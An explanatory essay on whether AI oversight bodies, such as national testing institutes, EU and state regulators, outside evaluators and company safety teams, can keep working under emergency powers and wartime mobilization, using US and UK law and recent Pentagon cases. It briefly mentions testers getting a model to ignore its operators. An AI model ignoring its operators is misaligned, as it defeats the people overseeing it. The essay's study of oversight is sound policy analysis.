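# Whether AI oversight institutions can survive emergency powers and wartime mobilization

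## Emergency powers, mobilization and the bodies that oversee AI

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government can use only after it declares or finds an emergency, or that an emergency expands. Governments use them to compel firms, classify information, waive rules and remove people, and any of these acts can also prevent overseers from checking what the government or its suppliers are doing. AI has recently come under this kind of oversight from public offices that test models, state agencies that receive accident reports, and private researchers who examine companies' claims.

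Suppose a cyberattack has shut down part of a country's electricity grid, and the defense ministry, citing an emergency statute, orders an AI company to deliver its newest model by Friday. The company's safety tests need three more weeks, and the outside evaluator has not started. Who could object, and on what authority?

### Four conditions that people often run together

In law, an emergency is an authorized official's finding that a certain situation exists, and declaring it allows the use of other powers. War is armed conflict, and a state can be at war without declaring it (the United States last declared war in 1942). Mobilization is the redirection of industry, research and people to war needs by order, contract or persuasion. A wartime footing is an official instruction to act as if at war, and it does not require a declared war or emergency.

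In the Korean War, the fighting, the mobilization law and the declaration of emergency came months apart. Fighting began in June 1950. In September, Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. President Truman proclaimed a national emergency only in December, and Congress never declared war.

Emergency powers, war and mobilization can also each occur without the others. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades, including long periods when the two countries exchanged no fire. British aircraft bombed Libya for seven months in 2011 with no state of emergency at home and no redirection of British industry. Some mobilization is routine. *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's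 audit arm, puts the number of orders that federal agencies moved to the front of suppliers' queues between fiscal years 2018 and 2024 at more than 2.5 million. Nearly all were for military goods and services, though the Pentagon's share is a rough estimate based on its count of prime contracts. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his ordinary authority over the Pentagon to tell its buyers to work on a wartime footing.

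Emergency powers and wartime mobilization can occur together. In June 2026 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to boost weapon supplies after fighting with Iran strained American reserves, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

The distinctions matter for oversight because legal safeguards mostly apply to declarations. A legislature can vote down an emergency or let it expire, but it has far fewer ways to intervene when a department speeds up its own work by memo.

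### The American statutes

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out a procedure for using emergency powers but grants almost none itself. The president proclaims an emergency, notifies Congress and names the statutes that the government will use. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has counted more than a hundred federal provisions that such a proclamation can make available. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice.

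Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not block. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional, and Congress replaced this one with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 Congress passed two resolutions to end the emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed both and Congress failed to override either veto.

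Presidents most often pair an emergency declaration with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and it lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It therefore reaches AI companies through their foreign customers, suppliers and investors. In January 2024, for example, the Commerce Department relied on an emergency over foreign hacking when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who train large models. The act is poorly suited to the grid case, in which a government wants a domestic company to hand over its own product.

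The DPA fits that case better. Three of its original seven titles survive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III offers money, through loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments, to expand production.
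- Title VII holds the general provisions, among them powers to obtain information from businesses, to form agreements with industry and to block certain corporate transactions.

Whether Title I reaches an unfinished AI model is a disputed question, which belongs with the compulsion of AI companies later on.

Despite its wartime origin, the DPA does not depend on a war or a declared emergency. Under current law the president may use Title I whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", provided he finds that the material is scarce and essential and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Russell noted that Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.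 Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention and faults administrations of both parties. Recent practice gives that complaint some support. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

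A declared national emergency does let the president waive one check in Title III, the requirement to notify the responsible committees of Congress in writing before making loans or guarantees totaling more than $50 million. Such notices could soon cover larger sums, since the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for DPA activities, compared with at least $13.1 billion that Congress has appropriated since fiscal 2020.

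### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of its powers will expire in six days unless Congress renews them. These powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived them that November until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defense bill then extended them to 30 September 2026.

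The Defense Production Act (DPA) powers did not lapse again on 30 September 2026, because a single sentence in a stopgap spending act extended them to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the act 90–6 and the House 370–48, and the president signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. General government funding also runs out on 11 December. Lawmakers were discussing another stopgap in late November, according to Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026), and it could easily include a further extension of the DPA.

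Sunset clauses in the Defense Production Act (DPA) restrain the government only slightly, because lapses are rare and other powers remain available during them. Congress has reauthorized DPA provisions at least 53 times since 1950, and the Congressional Research Service identifies only two lapses in the past forty years. The longer one ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the whole of the Gulf War without the DPA's expiring powers. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush issued an order that used other statutes, including the Selective Service Act, to keep prioritizing military orders. Several DPA provisions also have no sunset, including those for screening foreign investment and for voluntary agreements with industry.

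The better argument for the sunset is that it forces Congress to reopen the text. H.R. 7688, a bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and let the president invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also abolish the waiver of notices to Congress, but double the threshold for those notices to $100 million. By mid-August, the Senate had no companion bill. It is unclear how much the new condition would limit the president, because dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time and a president can quickly declare another. But it would at least tie the use of compulsory powers to a public declaration that Congress and the courts can examine.

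### A parliamentary comparison

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers more power than any of these American statutes, but for a much shorter time. If an emergency has occurred or is about to, and existing law would be too slow or uncertain, the government may make regulations that do anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning property. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then. Ministers may not use them to amend the Human Rights Act or the emergency provisions themselves, and must take into account the need to keep Parliament and the higher courts able to deal with challenges.

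An American emergency continues unless Congress gathers enough votes to end it, whereas British emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse unless Parliament votes to keep them. But British ministers can avoid this safeguard by using other laws. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they relied on a 1984 public health act and the new Coronavirus Act instead. The government said it had time to legislate. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued that ministers had avoided the 2004 Act because it would have exposed them to closer parliamentary scrutiny.

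### The bodies that oversee AI, and what they rest on

An oversight body is responsible for checking an activity it does not run. The bodies that now oversee frontier models, the general-purpose AI models whose capabilities are at or near the best of their time, differ most in what keeps them in existence.

| Body | Rests on | Legal basis | Who could end its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Executive decision; company consent for access | An office within the standards institute NIST, in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary or the president |
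| AI Security Institute, UK | Executive decision; company consent for access | A unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers |
| AI Office, EU | Statute, for its powers | A European Commission decision of January 2024, with powers under the EU AI Act | The EU's legislators; the Commission controls staffing |
| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, California | Statute | SB 53, signed September 2025 | The state legislature, Congress or a court |
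| Office in the Department of Financial Services, New York | Statute | RAISE Act, signed December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | The state legislature, Congress or a court |
| METR and other outside evaluators | Company consent | Agreements with developers | Any developer, by refusing access |
| Safety teams inside companies | Company consent | Employment and company policy | Management |

The two national testing institutes have the best technical access of any public bodies but the weakest legal basis. The American one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it and narrowed its mission without a vote in Congress. An executive order of June 2026, which matters mainly for control over releases, has a similarly weak basis because a president can revoke it with another order. Developers let both institutes test unreleased models under voluntary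 agreements, so each institute depends on its government's willingness to keep it running and on companies' willingness to give it access.

The EU AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, through the Commission, restrict or recall them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is still little record of their use.

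California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives any official the power to approve models before release.

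METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and reviews companies' risk reports, has no legal power over anyone, and neither do companies' own safety teams. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superhuman AI, and by May 2024 it had dissolved the team.

If the grid case happened in the United States, the people who knew most about the model would have the least authority to hold it back. The safety team could protest to managers, who could overrule it. METR could decline to vouch for the model. CAISI could warn the commerce secretary, who serves the same president as the officials who gave the order. California's attorney general might argue that the company had broken its own published framework by skipping tests, and the company would answer that a federal order left it no choice. The company has the clearest route because it could challenge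 the order in court, but only if it wanted to object.

### Where civilian oversight stops in peacetime

Some of these bodies would have no say over purely military AI even without an emergency. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems that anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act's recitals explain that a system with both civilian and military uses stays within its scope, and that a military system comes under the Act once someone puts it to civilian use. A company that sells one model to hospitals and to an army therefore still has duties under the Act for the civilian use, but a version built only for the army appears to fall outside it.

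Other laws and rules contain similar exemptions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defense and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The White House budget office's April 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI do not cover national security systems, the computer systems that serve intelligence, military command and weapons. NIST's mandatory security standards for federal computers have long excluded the same systems. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. Britain has no general AI statute.

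Military AI still gets some oversight when it is excluded from AI laws. The Pentagon has had a statutory office for operational testing since 1983, and Congress's armed services and intelligence committees can ask for briefings. But the European AI Office and the state agencies have no role, and people who work for the department that wants the system do most of the checking.

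## What it means for an oversight body to survive

Formal survival means that an oversight body still exists in law. Working survival is harder to establish, because it depends on whether the body still has access, staff, independence and an audience that must respond. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used a two-page memorandum to remove about three-quarters of the authorized civilian posts at the Pentagon's operational test office. The office survives formally, because no defense secretary can repeal the 1983 law that created it.

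### A five-part test

An oversight body survives in working order if it meets five conditions:

- Legal existence. A statute is the firmest basis, because only a new law can then end the body. An executive order, an internal policy or a contract gives way more easily.
- Access to the thing overseen. Overseers need the system itself, the test data and, for secret work, clearances and secure rooms.
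- Staff and money. The body needs enough people who understand the subject, and a budget that the activity's managers do not control.
- Protection from removal. Members can deliver an unwelcome finding without losing their posts for it.
- An audience obliged to respond. Someone with power over the activity has to receive the findings, and then act on them or explain why not.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and a body that meets all five can still do poor work. CAISI, which depends on executive decisions and companies' consent, would score badly on these conditions even in peacetime.

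### The Pentagon's test office after May 2025

The test office (the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) oversees the tests that the armed services run on their own weapons, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. It grew out of scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. Members of the two armed services committees recalled that history in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

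Hegseth's order of 27 May, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He also placed its senior executives on leave, appointed a Navy official to run it, and gave contracting officers seven days to end its outside contractor support.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later audited the results for Congress. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, according to Military Times' account of the audit (2026). The number had recovered from 30 to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber unit then had nine of its former ten posts, while the land warfare unit had five of its former nineteen. Some early reports, including Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*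 (2025), described a cut of only a little more than half because they started from the 94 people actually in post.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. In the four years before that, it had stayed between 237 and 266. Civilian posts fell faster than programs, so the number of programs per post rose from about 2.1 before the order to 5.8 at the lowest staffing level, and was 3.8 in January 2026. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff, but staff who assess individual programs also told GAO that they had taken on more weapons, some of them outside their expertise.

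Ending contractor support also cut off staff from the Pentagon's central test data for about two months, because an outside institute managed the data. Staff had less access to secure workspace for classified programs. The office also lost deputy directors whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had given it some standing in arguments with the services.

Congress still receives reports from the office, but it gets less information. It directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, and had not received that report by May 2026. By 31 July the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version whenever the main report is classified or restricted.

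### How much harm the cuts did

Hegseth's order does not explain every removal from the list. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, the services had canceled or merged others, and the office itself had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The last reason is difficult because an office that has lost most of its staff has a motive to find oversight unnecessary. One program removed was the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is due to supplement or replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*. The lawmakers asked Hegseth in August 2026 what part the staff cuts had played in shrinking the list.

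GAO concluded that the cuts to the test office raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. This is only weak evidence of safety, because weapons take years to reach the field and a smaller office is less likely to record such a fault.

The department argues that independent testing had accumulated duplicate work that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth relied on an internal review and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept a greater risk of soldiers dying from faulty new weapons because they can also die waiting for better ones. GAO's findings partly support the department. The changes streamlined some processes, and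 the office expanded its cyber and space work while shrinking elsewhere.

The argument about delay is serious, but it needs an estimate of how much delay the office's checks caused. The lawmakers complained that the department had given them no analysis to justify the reorganization. They also cited a December 2025 GAO review that found the Pentagon's test policies often failed to bring testers in early. Earlier involvement might speed up programs without reducing independent scrutiny, though programs would need more testers at the start.

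### Why the order reached "non-statutory" functions

Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately and to perform its "core statutory function" with the remaining staff. The wording reflects the limits of his power. Statutory functions are tasks required by law, so only a new law can lawfully end them. Departments add many other tasks through their own directives, agreements and habits, and a secretary can withdraw those with a signature. This second kind of oversight is waivable, meaning that it lasts as long as the officials in charge want it.

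The distinction protects less than it seems to, because a statute may leave out the programs that most need checking. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, the test office must by law oversee testing for major programs above certain cost thresholds and any others that its director or the secretary designates. The law does not name the "middle tier", a fast-track route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. In February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs. Staff told GAO they feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

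A statute can also impose a duty without guaranteeing the staff and money to carry it out. The 1983 law did not stop Hegseth from assigning the office's legal duties to 30 civilians. Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the office.

It is unclear how far the executive branch can go in this direction without breaking the law. In February 2026 all eleven judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator. The central issue was whether the executive can use staff cuts and internal orders to disable an agency that Congress created, without changing its statute, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit hears en banc argument in National Treasury Employees Union* (2026). The test office is in a stronger position than an agency facing near-total shutdown, but it is also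 unclear how far its staff could be cut before it could no longer perform its legal duties.

### The same line in the Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, applied the same distinction to AI in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles in data sharing, contracting and hiring. He told staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". Like his instruction to the Pentagon's buyers two months earlier, the memorandum cites no declared war or emergency.

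The memorandum calls for a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The board may waive non-statutory requirements and pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. It cannot waive the test office's statutory duties, but many AI-specific checks are set by policy, not statute. For example, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding. The directive already lets the deputy secretary waive most of that review in urgent cases.

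Other instructions in the memorandum could weaken testing without any waiver:

- The department's AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. An outside evaluator that needs longer would be late for every model.
- The AI office must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. A requirement that disappears in that revision needs no waiver.
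- The leading AI projects must report monthly on how quickly they deploy and improve. The memorandum does not ask for a matching report on what testers found.

The memorandum also requires any part of the department that refuses to give the AI office data to justify the refusal within seven days. It gave the test office no such right, although that office had gone without its main database for about two months in 2025.

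Hegseth reasoned that military AI is a race in which the risks of delay outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", a phrase that may refer to agreement among offices, the behavior of the models, or both. A reasonable case for the board is that large departments keep rules whose purpose nobody remembers, and a board that decides openly on each one would be better than managers who quietly ignore them. But a sound waiver depends on someone who knows what the requirement was for, and the test office now has fewer such people.

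Little is known about which requirements the board has waived. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, by Lopez for the Pentagon's news service, reports Hegseth's announcement of a "barrier removal SWAT team" with power to waive non-statutory requirements, but describes no requirement that the team had waived. The public text of the memorandum does not oblige the board to publish its decisions or to notify Congress or the test office, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the board has waived a paperwork rule or a safety test. The memorandum also ordered "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, which led to a dispute with Anthropic that is better discussed with the compulsion of AI companies.

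### Removing the inspectors general

A government can also keep an oversight office's staff but replace its leaders. Inspectors general audit and investigate federal departments from within. Since 2008, the law has required presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and their reasons before removing one. The Washington Times (2025) recounted that Congress tightened the rule after President Trump fired two inspectors general in 2020. Since 2022, the reasons have had to be substantive and specific to each case.

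On 24 January 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without the required 30 days' notice. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two cabinet agencies' inspectors general kept their jobs, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Agency heads then cut off the fired officials' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department.

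In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law when he fired the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. Losing 30 days in office was not "irreparable harm", she wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the required notice and removed them again a month later. The case continued over other remedies, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide it without a trial.

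Trump had already nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies by May 2025. The offices still met four of the test's conditions at least in part, since the dismissals did not repeal their statutes or abolish their staffs. But protection from removal had turned out to mean a month's delay that no court would enforce in time. Even a month's delay would outlast the decision in the grid emergency described earlier, where the ministry wants an AI model by Friday, but it would help only if the president observed the law.

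### The privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the effect of intelligence programs on Americans' rights, and its members can examine classified data. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In early 2025 Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

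On 2 April 2026 PCLOB's staff published *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which lists Williams as the only board member. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant and can also sweep in Americans' messages. Staff found that the program produced valuable intelligence and that compliance had improved. They also warned that the FBI's declining searches for Americans' information might cause it to miss threats, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Government figures released the same day put those searches at 7,413 in 2025, more than the year before but far below the 57,000 of 2023. Congress had until 20 April to renew the law.

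Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member. The board replied that its staff had followed rules that a full quorum adopted in October 2024. Williams had earlier defended those rules as a way to continue and publish substantive work as long as one member remained. Her defense has some merit, because without the rules, whoever removed the members could also have silenced the staff. Having only one member behind the report also doesn't make its findings false.

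The board lost the disagreement among its members. In 2023 it had split 3–2 over whether a court should approve searches for Americans' information, with Williams in the minority. After the three members of the majority left, Williams was the only remaining member. Readers of the 2026 report have no dissent to compare it with and cannot know what a full board would have changed.

The case shows why published reports should not be treated as proof of survival. By the five-part test, the privacy board kept its legal existence, its access, at least some of its staff and the attention of Congress. But its members lost their protection, and the board lost much of its independence as a result. The Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that helps states run elections, is a simpler example. Trump removed all of its members (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission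 With No Commissioners?*), so the commission existed in law with nobody on it.

The privacy board's former members challenged their removal in court. A district judge reinstated them in May 2025, but in July the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The dispute is partly over whether Congress restricted their removal at all, since the board's statute has no express limit. In November 2026, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the court to side with them.

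### The Supreme Court on removal

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not limit the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent on which dozens of independent agencies had relied. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes issuing binding rules for companies, judging cases against them and suing them.

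The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power or decide whether presidents can directly fire lower officials whom agency heads appoint. On the same day, it ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and predicted chaos in the lower courts.

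The Slaughter ruling quickly affected cases involving other agencies. The next day the justices declined to review the firing of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that the appeals court in Washington was still weighing in November how the ruling affected removals at two small government boards.

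For AI oversight, the ruling creates a tradeoff between authority and independence. If Congress gave a federal commission power to block the release of dangerous models or to fine developers, the commission would be exercising executive power over private companies, so the president could probably fire its members at will. A body that only tested models and published its findings would have a better argument for protection from removal, but companies and government departments could ignore its findings. The president would not need an emergency to fire members, so in a crisis this might be the quickest way to change an overseer's decision.

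Congress can still require a minimum number of members before an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a quorum rule would give some leverage to the Senate, which could refuse to confirm the president's nominees. That might prevent abuse when the agency is a regulator, but a quorum rule can make abuse easier when the agency is a watchdog. The privacy board had such a rule, so removing its members was enough to stop it from opening new investigations.

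The ruling does not affect overseers outside the executive branch. The president cannot fire California's attorney general or the head of GAO, which belongs to Congress. That independence let GAO publish a critical audit of the test office while Hegseth still ran the Pentagon, but GAO had no power to restore the missing posts.

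## The argument that emergencies require suspending oversight

Defenders of emergency government rarely want to abolish oversight. They want a government in danger to be able to set it aside for a time. The Pentagon's wartime-footing memorandum relies on a short version of their argument. The full version has six premises:

1. The threat is grave.
2. Delay in responding to it is costly.
3. Oversight causes delay.
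4. Oversight leaks secrets.
5. The executive judges the danger better than the people who check it.
6. The suspension will be temporary.

The conclusion is that the government should suspend oversight until the danger passes. The premise that suspensions will be temporary matters more than the premise that overseers can't keep secrets. Even if overseers can keep secrets, the argument that oversight causes delay still stands. But if suspensions tend to become permanent, suspending oversight for either reason does more harm.

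The political scientist Clinton Rossiter gave the argument its best-known form in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), which drew on Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. According to Brandon Johnson's *Executives in Crisis* (2020), Rossiter questioned whether a constitutional democracy could survive without a properly structured emergency system. But he attached strict conditions to such a system: the person who will hold the power should not decide that the crisis exists, the arrangement needs a set end, and officials must answer for everything they did.

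In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the more limited argument that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, because they are poorly placed to tell a necessary measure from an excessive one.

### A grave threat

In July 1861 Abraham Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. He asked Congress whether the government should be allowed to collapse to keep one law from being violated. Oversight institutions would collapse along with the state, so pausing their work seems a small loss by comparison.

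In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) calls this the existential rationale and argues that it does not apply to terrorism. An attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but the attackers could not set up a rival government afterward. Officials would still need strong powers for a short time, because a frightened public has to see them acting to prevent a second attack. But the same institutions would be governing years later, so officials also have to weigh any lasting damage to them. Ackerman would therefore let an emergency continue only if the legislature approves it by increasingly large majorities.

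The grid attack described at the start, in which a ministry demands an untested AI model by Friday, fits this account. The attack is serious, but the country would still have a government the following week.

A supporter of suspension could answer that a rival state with far more capable AI might overpower the country altogether. That would restore the existential rationale, but the emergency could be much longer. Lincoln acted alone for about ten weeks before Congress met, whereas a technological race can last for years. A faulty response also does more harm when the threat is grave. If the grid's recovery depends on one AI model, the government has reason to check that the model works as well as to hurry.

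### The price of waiting

The case for speed is strongest when harm compounds. If infections double every three days, a week's delay leaves about five times as many people infected, and an audit is unlikely to find anything that justifies such a delay. Other emergencies do fairly steady damage each day, and in those a check is worth the wait if it prevents more harm than the delay allows.

As a rough rule, testing an AI model is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm caused by the delay. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the model has a serious fault, times the chance that testing catches the fault and officials act on it, times the harm the fault would cause if nobody caught it. The harm from delay is the number of days lost times the harm caused by each lost day.

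Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of a serious fault that would cost $20 billion, and a 30-day test has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. The test avoids an expected loss of $400 million. If each day of delay costs $10 million, the delay costs $300 million, so testing has an expected net benefit of $100 million. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

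| Invented case | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Net value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $400 million | $300 million | +$100 million |
| The test prevents only 30 percent of failures | $240 million | $300 million | −$60 million |
| The test overlaps with other preparations and adds only 10 days | $400 million | $100 million | +$300 million |
| A seven-day test prevents 30 percent of failures | $240 million | $70 million | +$170 million |
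| Each day of delay costs $50 million | $400 million | $1.5 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| The delay also helps a rival | $400 million | $1.3 billion | −$900 million |

The defender of suspension is right if each day of delay costs $50 million, because even the seven-day test would then cost $350 million to avoid a loss of $240 million. An emergency can therefore justify skipping a test.

The seven-day case is probably more typical of real choices. The last 23 days of the full test avoid a further $160 million of expected loss but cost $230 million. On these numbers, the government should test for a week, deploy the model, and keep testing while people use it. Showing that 30 days is too long does not show that the government should deploy without any testing.

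Whether oversight delays deployment, and by how much, depends partly on when testing starts. Suppose testing takes 30 days and engineers need 20 days to install and secure the model. If both start on the first day, testing adds only 10 days. If testing starts after the engineers finish, it adds 30 and appears to be responsible for the whole delay, although 20 of those days come from starting late.

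Whether testing is worthwhile depends most on the chance of a fault and the cost of a failure, which are also the hardest inputs to estimate. Under the starting assumptions, testing breaks even when the chance of a fault is 3 percent. Nobody can reliably tell 3 percent from 4 percent for a new model, and a government that stops testing also stops collecting evidence that might improve the estimate.

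#### Adding a rival

In the table's last case, a 30-day delay raises the chance that a rival gains a lasting advantage by two percentage points. Such an advantage would cost $50 billion, so the delay adds $1 billion to the expected cost of waiting, which outweighs everything else. Most of the argument about AI races is in effect about how much a delay raises that chance. A country might lose almost nothing by waiting a month if it has a six-month lead, but a great deal if it is level with its rival.

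A race also raises the expected loss from skipping the test. Developers in a hurry make more mistakes, and a public failure could give the rival an advantage. If the chance of a fault rises to 10 percent and the cost of failure to $30 billion, the test avoids an expected loss of $1.5 billion and is again worth doing, even with a rival.

The rival can make the same calculation. If both countries test for 30 days, neither gains on the other, and each has an expected cost of $700 million: $300 million from the delay and $400 million from failures that the test does not prevent. If both skip the test, neither gains on the other, and each has an expected cost of $800 million from failures. Each is then $100 million worse off than if both had tested, but each still has a reason to skip the test, because skipping it either wins an advantage or denies one to the other side. This is a prisoner's dilemma,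 in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It helps explain why a government might sincerely believe that it has no time for oversight, and why that belief would be more convincing if the government had also tried to find out whether its rival would slow down.

### Secrets

The secrecy premise is unusually strong for AI. A report on how testers got a model to ignore its operators is as useful to an attacker as it is to the developer, and every additional reader adds some risk. Overseers do sometimes leak. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after he let a reporter see an unreleased, though unclassified, draft report on the Iran-Contra affair.

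But overseers are usually a small fraction of the people who know a secret. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, spies who did some of the worst damage to American intelligence, were employees of the CIA and the FBI. Removing a few dozen cleared testers from a program that employs thousands would reduce the risk of leaks only slightly.

A government can also design checks that work in secret. The legal scholar David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials should stay within the law even in emergencies, and that legislatures, courts and ministries share the job of inventing ways to make this possible. One of his examples is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, created in 1997 to hear deportation cases involving national security. The commission can consider secret evidence, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees and challenges it on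 behalf of the person facing deportation.

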